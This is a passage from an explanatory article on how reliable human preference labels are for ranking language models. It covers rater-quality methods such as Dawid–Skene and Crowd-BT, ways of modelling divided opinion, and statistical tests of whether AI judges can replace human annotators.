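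The experts' answer differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these pairs, including cases where one group called a tie. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 pairs. A similar analysis of MT-Bench compared the benchmark's authors with recruited experts on 246 items and found that they chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

Some of these reversals would happen even if experts and crowdworkers had identical tastes. If opinion split 80 to 20 on every pair and nobody called a tie, two unanimous pairs of raters from the same population would choose opposite winners 11% of the time. The 9.2% therefore shows that two raters can easily reverse a unanimous label from two others, but not that experts judge by different standards.

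Despite the reversals, the experts' and crowdworkers' votes ranked the six models in the same order. The same was true of the six models in MT-Bench. Many of the differences cancel out, because a model that loses some comparisons when the raters change will win others.

The cancellation wasn't complete, though. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two adjacent models in the MultiPref ranking were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates they had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha resampled the pairs, at least one model changed rank in 28% of the samples.

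A longer leaderboard squeezes more models into the same range, so a change of this size is more likely to reorder it. Jha calculated the chance that at least one model would move if the models were evenly spaced:

| Number of models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one moves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.9997 |

Jha trusts the longer rows partly because the first row matches the 28% from resampling. But the six real models weren't evenly spaced, and four of the five gaps between them were under 3 points. Applying the same method to the actual gaps gives a chance of about 60%, so the match looks like a coincidence and the 0.86 is only a rough estimate. Even so, an unchanged ranking of six models is weak evidence that a ranking of 20 would stay the same with different raters. However, one swap in the middle of a long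 leaderboard may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the top model is better than the one they already use.

Jha also had three AI judges compare a sample of the MultiPref pairs. Counting only pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict when the order of the responses changed, all three agreed more often with the crowdworkers:

| AI judge | Agreed with experts | Agreed with crowdworkers |
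|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

The differences are small. On the full sample they shrink to between 2 and 4 points, and two of the three are no longer clearly different from zero. Jha couldn't explain the pattern. One untested possibility is that the AI judges' training data came mostly from crowdworkers. Still, a developer who validates an AI judge against human labels could get a slightly better or worse result depending on whom they hired to write the labels.

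### Which uses can rely on averages?

A developer who wants to know which of two chatbots people prefer can rely on an average, even if kappa is close to zero. The same goes for ranking several models or checking whether a new version is an improvement. The developer needs enough prompts, enough different raters, and raters who resemble the people the developer cares about.

Labels for individual items need more caution. If raters split 70 to 30 on a pair of responses, a single rater has a 30% chance of picking the less popular one. This matters when a developer uses the label to decide which response to show as a good example, which items to send to an expert, or whether an AI judge got a particular comparison right. An AI judge that always chose the more popular response would match only 70% of single labels on such pairs. Several judgements per item would give a fairer test.

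Reward-model training also uses labels one at a time. Developers commonly train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, but the model calculates each score from the text of the response, and training adjusts the model so that the preferred response tends to score higher. Zhang and colleagues note that developers with several labels per pair usually combine them by majority vote, but that often there is only one. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained models on MultiPref using one randomly chosen judgement of the four for each pair, to imitate typical practice, and tested them against the majority vote.

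Jha argues that uses like this are unsafe however many labels there are, but tested only the AI judges and presents the claim about reward models as a conjecture. That conjecture is probably too strong, because a reward model learns from thousands of pairs, so random errors partly cancel out, as they did in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation. OpenAI's success with InstructGPT also fits this view.

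Combining many judgements doesn't cancel a preference that the chosen raters share and the eventual users don't, such as a liking for long answers. More labels from the same raters will only teach the reward model that preference more reliably. The model also can't learn much about what suits an unusual prompt if its only evidence is one person's choice.

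## Can one person's judgements be checked against a consensus or a fitted model?

Comparing a rater's choices with everyone else's is a good way to find people who are guessing. But the comparison also flags careful raters with unusual tastes, and it fails when most people make the same mistake.

### Matching the majority of the others

The simplest check is the share of a rater's choices that match the majority of the other people who judged the same pairs. The rater's own vote must be left out of that majority because it would inflate the match rate. Suppose three people judge each pair. One chooses by tossing a coin, and the other two agree with each other 60% of the time. When those two agree, the coin-tosser matches them half the time. When they split, the coin-tosser has the deciding vote and always ends up in the majority. Counting that vote gives a match rate of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 ×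 1, or 70%. Leaving it out, and skipping the pairs on which the other two split, gives 50%, the rate expected from a coin toss.

The raw share can still mislead, because it depends on the pairs. If opinion splits 60 to 40, a sound rater (someone whose choices are typical of the population) will side with the majority only 60% of the time. On pairs that split 90 to 10, the same rater will do so 90% of the time. A fairer check compares the number of matches with the number a sound rater would get on the same pairs. For 50 pairs of each kind, that is

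50 × 0.6 + 50 × 0.9 = 75

with a standard deviation of

√(50 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 50 × 0.9 × 0.1) = √16.5, or about 4

A rater with 72 matches is less than one standard deviation below the expected 75, and about a quarter of sound raters would score that low or lower. A rater with 63 is almost three standard deviations below, and only about one sound rater in 400 would score that low. That is a good reason to look at the rater's work, though a pool of 1,000 sound raters would probably include two or three such scores. If all 100 pairs had split 60 to 40, 63 matches would be slightly better than expected.

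This calculation assumes we know how opinion splits and which response is more popular. If we have only five other raters, their majority will favour the less popular response on nearly a third of the 60–40 pairs. This lowers the expected number of matches from 75 to about 71, and a score of 63 is only about two standard deviations below that.

### Misfit statistics

Education researchers can run a similar check even if only one person judged each pair. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays, two at a time. They scored the essays with a Rasch model, which for paired comparisons has the same form as Bradley–Terry. The scores give the probability that the higher-scoring essay wins any comparison. Judges who often choose against these probabilities are called misfitting,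 and the software can identify them during judging.

The usual measure is called infit:

infit = sum of (outcome − p)² / sum of p × (1 − p)

Here p is the model's probability that the favourite wins, and the outcome is 1 if the judge chose the favourite and 0 otherwise. A sound judge has an infit of about 1. These are the results for three judges who each compared 50 pairs of both kinds:

| Judge | Matches on 60–40 pairs | Matches on 90–10 pairs | Total | Infit |
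|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 30 | 45 | 75 | 1.00 |
| Unusual on close pairs | 18 | 45 | 63 | 1.15 |
| Unusual on lopsided pairs | 30 | 33 | 63 | 1.58 |

Choosing the less favoured option adds 0.81 to the numerator of infit on a 90–10 pair but only 0.36 on a 60–40 pair. Infit is therefore good at detecting lapses on obvious pairs but less sensitive to a judge who leans the other way on close ones. Even so, if a judge picks the favoured option on only 18 of 50 close pairs when 30 are expected, the shortfall is very unlikely to be chance.

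*Judge Infit*, a help page from No More Marking, a company that runs comparative judgement for schools, says a judge should make at least 20 decisions before anyone relies on their infit. It also warns that infit depends on the material, the number of judges and how many decisions each makes. The company suggests contacting any judge whose infit is much more than two standard deviations above the average. A cut-off like this compares judges only with each other, so if many of them are careless, none may stand out.

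### Estimating error rates and labels together

Majority voting gives every rater the same weight, which seems wrong if some are more accurate than others. But measuring accuracy seems to require the correct labels, which are what the developer is trying to find. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for patient records by estimating both at once:

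1. Use the majority label as a first guess for each item.
2. Treating these guesses as correct, calculate how often each rater gives each label to items of each kind.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities, until the results stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example of the third step. Two raters label an item A and a third labels it B. The table shows how likely these labels are if the item is really A and if it is really B:

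| | If the item is A | If the item is B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all items | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Rater 1 answers A | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Rater 2 answers A | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Rater 3 answers B | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.00975 | 0.0768 |

The probability of B is 0.0768 / (0.0768 + 0.00975), or 89%, even though most raters chose A. This is partly because B is more common. If the two labels were equally common, the probability of B would still be 66%, because the third rater is more accurate than the other two.

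The model can also use raters who often disagree with others. Once it has identified the pattern, someone who always answers a two-way question wrongly is as informative as someone who is always right. A rater who gives the same answer to every item has no effect on the result. But Passonneau and Carpenter warn that if too many raters are systematically wrong, the model can't distinguish correct answers from errors.

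They applied the model to the meanings of 45 English words in context, with labels from up to 25 crowdworkers per sentence. Most of the labels had a high estimated certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and they cost less than half as much as the trained annotators' labels. The certainty estimates depend on the assumptions that each sentence has one correct label and that raters make mistakes independently.

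### Adding reliability to Bradley–Terry

Crowd-BT applies the same idea to rankings. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, gave each rater a reliability, η, which is the probability that the rater agrees with the true preference:

P(rater chooses A) = η × P(A beats B) + (1 − η) × P(B beats A)

If A has an 80% chance of beating B, a rater with a reliability (η) of 0.9 will choose A with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. When η is 1, the formula is ordinary Bradley–Terry. When η is 0.5, the rater chooses at random, so their choices don't affect the ranking. When η is near 0, the rater usually chooses the wrong item, so the model treats their vote for A as evidence for B.

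Chen and colleagues simulated 100 raters, who made 4,000 judgements in total to rank 100 items. Accuracy is the share of all pairs of items that the final ranking put in the correct order. For the last column, the researchers first estimated each rater's reliability from five "gold" pairs with known answers.

| Average reliability | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT | Crowd-BT with gold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
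| 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Crowd-BT helped most when good and bad raters were mixed. When most raters were usually wrong, its ranking followed the majority and was almost exactly backwards. Five gold pairs per rater were enough to fix this.

On real data, Crowd-BT, which estimates each rater's reliability, was only slightly more accurate than Bradley–Terry. Chen and colleagues asked 624 people which of two texts was harder to read, using 491 documents with known reading levels. With 12,728 comparisons, accuracy was 0.698 for Crowd-BT and 0.682 for Bradley–Terry, each at its best setting. The raters were fairly good to begin with, so there was less error to correct. They also made only about 20 comparisons each on average, too few to estimate any one rater's reliability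 precisely.

Researchers still build on this approach. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) combines rater quality with a Bayesian version of Bradley–Terry. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) tests Crowd-BT alongside models that give each rater their own noise level, so near-random raters have little influence.

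### What newer methods add

The Dawid–Skene model usually ends by choosing the most probable label for each item, which discards the remaining uncertainty. *STABLEVAL* keeps that uncertainty in the score, so a response with a 60% chance of being correct, a 30% chance of being partly correct and a 10% chance of being wrong gets 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.75 of a point. A system's score is the average over its responses.

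The researchers tested this on MT-Bench by repeatedly dropping some of the 65 annotators and recalculating the ranking of the six models. The standard deviation of a model's rank averaged 0.259 places with majority voting, 0.223 with Dawid–Skene and 0.197 with *STABLEVAL*. *STABLEVAL* and majority voting produced the same final order. On a much smaller dataset of 39 medical summaries with two annotators, *STABLEVAL* was less stable than majority voting (0.587 compared with 0.503).

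Another problem with the MT-Bench test is that its annotators compared responses rather than marking each one as correct or incorrect. The researchers converted each win into "correct", each tie into "partial" and each loss into "incorrect", so a middling answer could be "correct" against a weak opponent and "incorrect" against a strong one. Some of the model's estimated rater error is probably due to differences between opponents.

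In simulations where 40% of annotators were adversarial, *STABLEVAL*'s scores had about a third less error than majority voting's, and Dawid–Skene's had even less error. But even majority voting ranked 98.8% of pairs of systems correctly. With only three labels per item, a common number in practice, *STABLEVAL*'s scores had more error than majority voting's.

Pandita and colleagues found that accounting for the same people rating many items also changes how many raters each item needs, though they don't score individual raters. When they compared the full spread of ratings, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 per conversation in one dataset and from 9 to 20 per comment in another. Many preference datasets have three or fewer raters per item.

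### A consistent minority can look like noise

Majority matching, misfit statistics, Dawid–Skene and Crowd-BT all assume one correct label per item or one underlying order. That assumption is reasonable for reading difficulty but often false for preferences.

Suppose 80% of raters prefer detailed answers and 20% prefer brief ones, but everyone prefers accurate answers to inaccurate ones. Suppose also that half the pairs differ only in length and half only in accuracy. A rater who prefers brief answers will agree with the majority on every accuracy pair and on none of the length pairs, which is a 50% match rate, the same as tossing a coin. Crowd-BT would estimate this rater's reliability at about 0.5, so none of their votes would count, including those for accurate answers.

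If every pair differed only in length, the rater's estimated reliability would be close to 0, so Crowd-BT would count each of their votes for a brief answer as evidence that the detailed one was better.

Repeat judgements would easily separate a consistent rater like this from a coin-tosser.

Models that assume one true label can also turn divided opinion into near-certainty. Suppose seven people prefer A, three prefer B, and the model estimates that each person is right 70% of the time. A's four extra votes make the model's odds that A is correct (0.7 / 0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a 97% chance.

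Whitehouse and Pollitt consider it an advantage that the Rasch model fails if judges disagree about what counts as good work, because the failure reveals the disagreement. But a small dissenting minority probably wouldn't make the whole model fail. They would more likely appear as a few judges with high infit, and the organisers might then remove them. According to a Loughborough University blog post, Kelly and colleagues object to this practice because they see a tension between relying on experts' overall judgement and removing experts who may understand quality differently.

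RM Compare's *Judge Misfit*, a guide from a software vendor, recommends reading a sample of a misfitting judge's comparisons and asking the judge to explain them. For example, the judge may consistently favour creative work with technical flaws, and the team can discuss that preference. If several judges show the same pattern of misfit, the instructions may be unclear.

### When most people are wrong together

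The data-labelling company Surge AI uses a logic puzzle to show the opposite problem, where a question has a correct answer but most people miss it. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one?

The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. About 80% of people say it's impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married.

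Asking more people makes the consensus on this puzzle more likely to be wrong. One person has an 80% chance of giving the wrong answer, while the majority of an eleven-person panel has a 99% chance. The people who solved the puzzle would almost never match the majority of the others, so a developer who paid for agreement would penalise them. Dawid–Skene wouldn't usually help, because it starts from the majority label and nothing in the answers would show that the majority was wrong.

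Surge AI adds that raters in a shared office may discuss their answers if they know that agreement determines their score. The company sells labelling by its own workforce, so it has an interest in criticising competitors' methods, but raters paid to match the consensus do have a reason to predict what others will choose instead of reporting their own view.

Gold pairs protect better against shared errors, as in Chen and colleagues' simulation, if their correct answers were established independently. Chen and colleagues also suggest creating gold pairs from comparisons that more than ten raters have judged almost unanimously. Such pairs could catch raters who guess, but not a misconception that nearly all raters share.

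### Modelling more than one opinion

If people legitimately differ, a developer can stop trying to recover a single answer. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) survey more than 110 works and sort the methods partly by whether they predict one consensus label, the full distribution of labels, each group's label or each individual's label.

The simplest option is to keep the distribution of votes, such as a 70–30 split, instead of recording only a win for A. In an example from Surge AI, three of five raters found one tweet unfunny, and all five found another unfunny. A majority vote labels both tweets unfunny, even though 40% of raters found the first one funny and none found the second funny. Keeping the distribution can also make comparisons between models more sensitive. In one of Pandita and colleagues' simulations, detecting a difference between two models took 1,000 ratings with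 a measure based on the spread of ratings, and 5,000 with accuracy against the most common label.

To allow for groups of raters with different preferences, a developer could fit two Bradley–Terry rankings instead of one and estimate which better matches each rater's choices. In the example about length, one ranking would favour detailed answers and the other brief ones. Adding groups will almost always improve the fit to existing judgements, so the developer would need to check whether it also helps to predict judgements that weren't used to fit the model. The members of a group can also share a habit, such as always clicking on the left-hand answer, rather than a preference.

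Other methods define the groups in advance. NUTMEG, one of the models in the survey, estimates raters' competence and predicts labels separately for each demographic group. It can therefore preserve a difference between groups while discounting careless raters within them. But Xu and Jurgens report mixed evidence on whether demographic information helps. It doesn't consistently explain why people differ on tasks such as judging sentiment or the similarity of words, and a model with little data on a group may reproduce stereotypes about it.

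Some models learn to predict each rater's labels. Jury Learning does this using the text and the rater's identity and demographic information, and lets a developer choose who sits on a simulated jury. Most people label only a few items, so the most successful methods share information between raters. The estimate for someone with five judgements stays close to the average, while the estimate for someone with 500 depends mostly on their own choices. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a mental-health dataset annotated by clinicians, uses a version of Bradley–Terry with parameters for each annotator to smooth the labels while preserving important differences between clinicians.

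None of these methods would identify the right answer to the married-person puzzle. A distribution would give the wrong answer 80% of the weight, and a model with two groups might separate the people who solved the puzzle from the rest without showing which group was right. A developer still has to decide which disagreements are worth preserving.

### Scoring predictions of disagreement

Ordinary accuracy is a poor way to score a model that predicts divided opinion. If people split 70 to 30, predictions of 51–49 and 99–1 both name the right winner and count as equally correct. Kraus and Kroll recommend "soft" measures that compare whole distributions, such as cross-entropy. If p is the real preference share and q is the predicted one, then

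cross-entropy = −[p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

Lower is better, but the results can be misleading:

| Real split | Predicted split | Error in percentage points | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–30 | 60–40 | 10 | 0.63 |
| 70–30 | 80–20 | 10 | 0.64 |
| 50–50 | 50–50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 90–10 | 75–25 | 15 | 0.40 |

The perfect prediction has the worst score because cross-entropy is higher when opinion is more evenly divided. This doesn't matter when comparing two models on the same pairs, but it makes scores from different datasets hard to compare. Subtracting the lowest possible score for each pair fixes this. Errors of the same size can still receive different penalties, as the first two rows show. Xu and Jurgens cite research that criticises cross-entropy, and to a lesser extent measures based on the divergence between distributions, for such reasons.

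Kraus and Kroll also suggest checking whether a model predicts which items divide people, by comparing the entropy (a measure of how evenly opinion is split) of the real and predicted distributions. But a 70–30 split has the same entropy as a 30–70 split, so a model that predicted the wrong winner every time could still get a perfect score. This check is therefore useful only alongside one that tests whether the model predicts which response people preferred.

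The real distribution of opinion is also uncertain when few people have judged each pair. If opinion splits 70 to 30, three raters will be unanimous 37% of the time, and a model that correctly predicted 70–30 would then look wrong.

The natural way to test a model's predictions about individual raters is to hide some of each rater's choices and count how many the model predicts correctly. The result can't be perfect if the rater is inconsistent. If someone picks their favourite 85% of the time, even a model that always predicted their favourite would be right about only 85% of their choices.

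## What does an AI judge's agreement with people show?

Developers often use an AI judge because it is faster and cheaper than paying people. A common defence is that the judge agrees with people at least as often as people agree with each other, as GPT-4 did on MT-Bench. But a judge can meet this standard just by picking the response most people prefer. That is useful to a developer who wants to know the majority's preference, but it doesn't show that the judge's verdicts are better than a person's.

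### Predicting the majority

If 70% of people prefer the numbered steps and 30% prefer the other carpet answer, two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time. An AI judge that always picks the steps agrees with a random person 70% of the time. In general, if a judge always picks the more popular answer, its rate of agreement with a random person equals the share of people who prefer that answer.

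| Split of opinion | Two people agree | Majority-picking judge agrees with a person |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 60 to 40 | 52% | 60% |
| 70 to 30 | 58% | 70% |
| 80 to 20 | 68% | 80% |
| 90 to 10 | 82% | 90% |

When opinion is divided but not evenly split, a judge that gives the majority answer agrees with people more often than they agree with each other, whether or not the majority is right. About 80% of people get the married-person puzzle wrong. A judge that made the same mistake would agree with a random person 80% of the time, while two random people would agree 68% of the time. A judge that solved the puzzle would agree with 20% of people.

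An AI judge can also agree with people as often as they agree with each other while making systematic errors. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on every pair of responses, and the judge picks the more popular response on 70% of pairs. It then agrees with a random person 58% of the time, as a second person would. Asking several more people would usually reveal the more popular response, but asking the judge again may just produce the same answer. If the judge's errors all favour longer responses, a wordy chatbot will rank too high, and testing on more prompts won't correct this.

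### A judge of persuasive arguments

In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a paper on generating text such as persuasive arguments, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a judge. They had 288 people compare 50 pairs of arguments for a ban on single-use plastics. Each person judged ten pairs and could not declare a tie. Two people judging the same pair agreed 56.0% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.118. The AI judge agreed with the majority on 72.0% of pairs, which the paper describes as substantially above the human baseline.

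The judge's 72.0% agreement with the majority of about 58 people should be compared with 65.2%, the average share of people on the majority side of a pair. The 56.0% measures how often two people agree with each other, which happens less often than one person agreeing with the majority. With only 50 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the judge is about 60% to 84%, so the judge may be no better than a typical person at picking the more popular argument.

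We can also estimate how often the judge agreed with a random person. If its success didn't depend on how divided people were, the estimate would be 0.72 × 0.652 + 0.28 × 0.348, or 57%. The judge did somewhat better on the more lopsided pairs, which raises the estimate to about 59%.

| | Agreement with a random person | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 56.0% | 65.2% |
| The AI judge | About 59% (estimate) | 72.0% |

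The judge's lead is therefore about 3 points in one column and 7 in the other, compared with the 16 points the published figures seem to show.

Bamberger and colleagues also compared the AI judge with people like for like, by leaving out one person at a time and checking whether that person or the judge agreed with more of the remaining people. The judge did at least as well as the person 84.1% of the time. However, this figure counts ties in the judge's favour, and the two tie whenever they choose the same argument. A coin toss would score about 67% on this measure, and another person chosen at random about 78%. The judge probably did better than a second person, but by much less than 84.1% suggests.

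The judge had also scored the arguments beforehand, so the researchers could group the pairs by the gap between the two scores. People agreed with each other about equally often whether the gap was small (58.4% of the time) or large (58.3%).

### Replacing one rater with a model

Another fair comparison is to replace one person on a panel with the model and see whether agreement changes. Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) did this in *ACORN*, using models that are now old. Five crowdworkers rated each of 3,500 explanations of answers to common-sense questions, on criteria such as whether the explanation was factual. The researchers then replaced a random rater with a model and recalculated alpha.

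If alpha falls, the model's ratings differ from people's more than people's ratings differ from each other. If it stays the same, the model agrees with people about as much as they agree with each other. Brassard and colleagues interpreted a rise as a sign that the model also tended to side with the majority. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral kept alpha steady or raised it slightly on most criteria, while the smaller Gemma 2 lowered it on most.

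The carpet example shows why a rise in kappa isn't necessarily an improvement. If opinion splits 70 to 30 on every comparison, kappa for five people is 0.16. If a judge that always picks the majority's choice replaces one of them, the four pairs of raters that include the judge, out of ten, agree 70% of the time instead of 58%. Kappa rises to about 0.26, but the panel represents one fewer person.

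Steady agreement also doesn't make a model a good substitute for the whole panel. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the majority's at 0.72 on average. The best correlation among the four models varied by criterion, from 0.54 for spotting unnecessary information to 0.93 for judging whether an explanation contrasted the possible answers.

Brassard and colleagues also tested whether a model could help a smaller panel. The majority label from two people and a model correlated at 0.83 with the original five-person majority, compared with 0.89 for three people. This comparison favours people, because the third person's vote, unlike the model's, had counted towards the original majority. The researchers recommended against replacing human raters completely.

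### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a test that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator, such as Meg.
2. For each item, compare how well the model and Meg each match the remaining annotators. Whichever matches better gets a point, and both get one if they tie.
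3. Test whether the model's share of points is significantly higher than Meg's share minus a cost allowance, ε.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for the number of tests.
5. The model passes if it beats at least half the annotators.

The cost allowance reflects the money and effort saved by using the model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. A model can therefore pass even if it is slightly worse than the people it replaces.

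For example, suppose Meg and the model tie on 60 of 100 items, the model does better on 18 and Meg does better on 22, so the model has 78 points and Meg has 82. With an allowance of 0.1, the model doesn't beat Meg (p = 0.17), but with an allowance of 0.2 it does (p = 0.007). The allowance is larger for experts because they cost more, so the same answers would count as a loss if Meg were a crowdworker and a win if she were an expert. In the researchers' data, nearly every model passed with an allowance above 0.3, and nearly every model failed with one below 0.05.

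Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them with at least one prompting method. The exception was MT-Bench, the source of the best-known claim that AI judges match human agreement. GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of its comparisons but beat none of the three experts. This may be partly because there were only 120 comparisons, with about two experts on each.

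The test can reward a model for giving most items the same score that people usually give. On SummEval, a dataset of ratings of summaries, Mistral had the highest average share of points, even though its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Experts had given 89% of summaries the top score for factual consistency, and Calderon and colleagues found that only Mistral's scores were similarly lopsided. They suggest giving more weight to rare labels in such cases.

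Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, a judge that always predicts the annotators' majority vote gets the highest possible score. So although the test compares the model and each person fairly, it measures how well each predicts the other annotators. They suggest that a developer who trusts one expert more than the crowd check whether the model matches that expert better than non-experts do.

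### How results vary between tasks

A judge that works well on one task can fail on another. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues compared 11 models with human judgements on 20 datasets. GPT-4o had the highest average kappa on tasks with categories, at only 0.28. Its kappa ranged from −0.24 on a set of safety ratings to 0.84 on a set of comparisons between responses. On a version of those comparisons designed to mislead judges, its kappa fell to 0.58, and a smaller Mixtral model's fell from 0.50 to 0.07.

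Newer models do better on some tasks, but their results still vary. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 20 datasets with a version of rater replacement that doesn't need the same people to judge every item. This version suits preference data, where each person often judges only a few pairs.

The procedure repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and calculates alpha with and without the replacement. The model passes if, with 95% confidence, the replacement increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by no more than a tenth. If alpha is 0.28 for people alone, disagreement is 0.72 and can rise by at most 0.072.

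These are some of the average alphas:

| Task | Three people | Two people and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Two people and GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences between responses (MultiPref) | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Sentiment of restaurant reviews | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Fit between images and captions | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

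Every model tested on the restaurant reviews passed, and none passed on captions or persuasiveness. Overall, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) with a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. With the best of up to five prompts, they passed in 95 (47%), although trying several prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

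The test tracks accuracy well when people are usually right. In one dataset of photographs with known correct labels, people chose the correct label 94% of the time. Omar and colleagues found that 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and 8 of these passed the test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. They acknowledge that the test can't detect errors that a model shares with people.

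Passing the test means little when people barely agree. On a dataset of preferences between AI-generated videos, alpha for three people was 0.04. Replacing one of them with a coin toss would lower alpha by 0.03, to about 0.01. The test allows a loss of 0.096, so a coin toss would pass. In simulations, random judges started to pass when human alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs had a lower alpha than that.

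A pass can also hide differences between groups of people. On a dataset of safety ratings, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters. When they tested 13 demographic groups separately, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. For developers who want to preserve differences of opinion, they propose a stricter version of the test, which a model fails if it raises agreement too much. A judge that always predicts the majority rating could fail this version even if it passes the ordinary test.

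### When AI judges agree with each other

Some researchers also report how often several AI judges agree, but this is weak evidence that the judges are right. Suppose two judges each pick the longer response on 90% of pairs, regardless of content. They will agree 82% of the time. If the longer response is equally likely to appear on either side and the labels are "left" and "right", kappa will be 0.64, higher than in most studies of human preferences, even though the judges' choices contain no information about quality beyond length. Wu and Aji's two judges agreed with each other far more than either did with people, which is some evidence that AI judges share preferences.

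*From Feelings to Metrics* studies "vibe-testing", in which users try out models informally on their own tasks. It imitated this by having AI judges compare answers to coding problems from the point of view of imagined users, such as a beginner or an advanced developer. The judges agreed with one another 78% of the time on average, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.39. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 64%. It was this high because the labels recorded which model won, and the judges often favoured the same model.

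For the beginner, for instance, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on only 3% of the original problems. The researchers noticed that GPT-5.1 often gave concise solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long, tutor-like answers. Beginners may really prefer those, or the judges may share a bias toward long answers, and the judges' agreement can't show which. Both models also served as judges. Some of the agreement may also have come from automatic code tests, which decided the winner whenever only one answer was correct.

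In the same study, people agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time on the original problems. But the researchers had chosen comparisons on which at least two AI judges agreed, so these were probably easier than average. People agreed with each other on 94% of them. When the researchers rewrote the problems to suit each user, agreement between people and the AI judges was low, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

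Position bias is fairly easy to detect by swapping the order of the answers, as *From Feelings to Metrics* did. Length is harder to deal with, because longer answers may really be better. For one of the methods Bamberger and colleagues used to generate arguments, length alone explained 48% to 63% of the variation in AI judges' scores, depending on the topic. The judges were models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so this wasn't specific to one company. Some of the longer arguments may have made better points, but the researchers thought the link was strong enough to distort comparisons between methods, so they compared only arguments whose lengths were within five characters of each other. This rules out length as the reason an argument won, but the judges could still share a bias towards something else, such as a confident tone.
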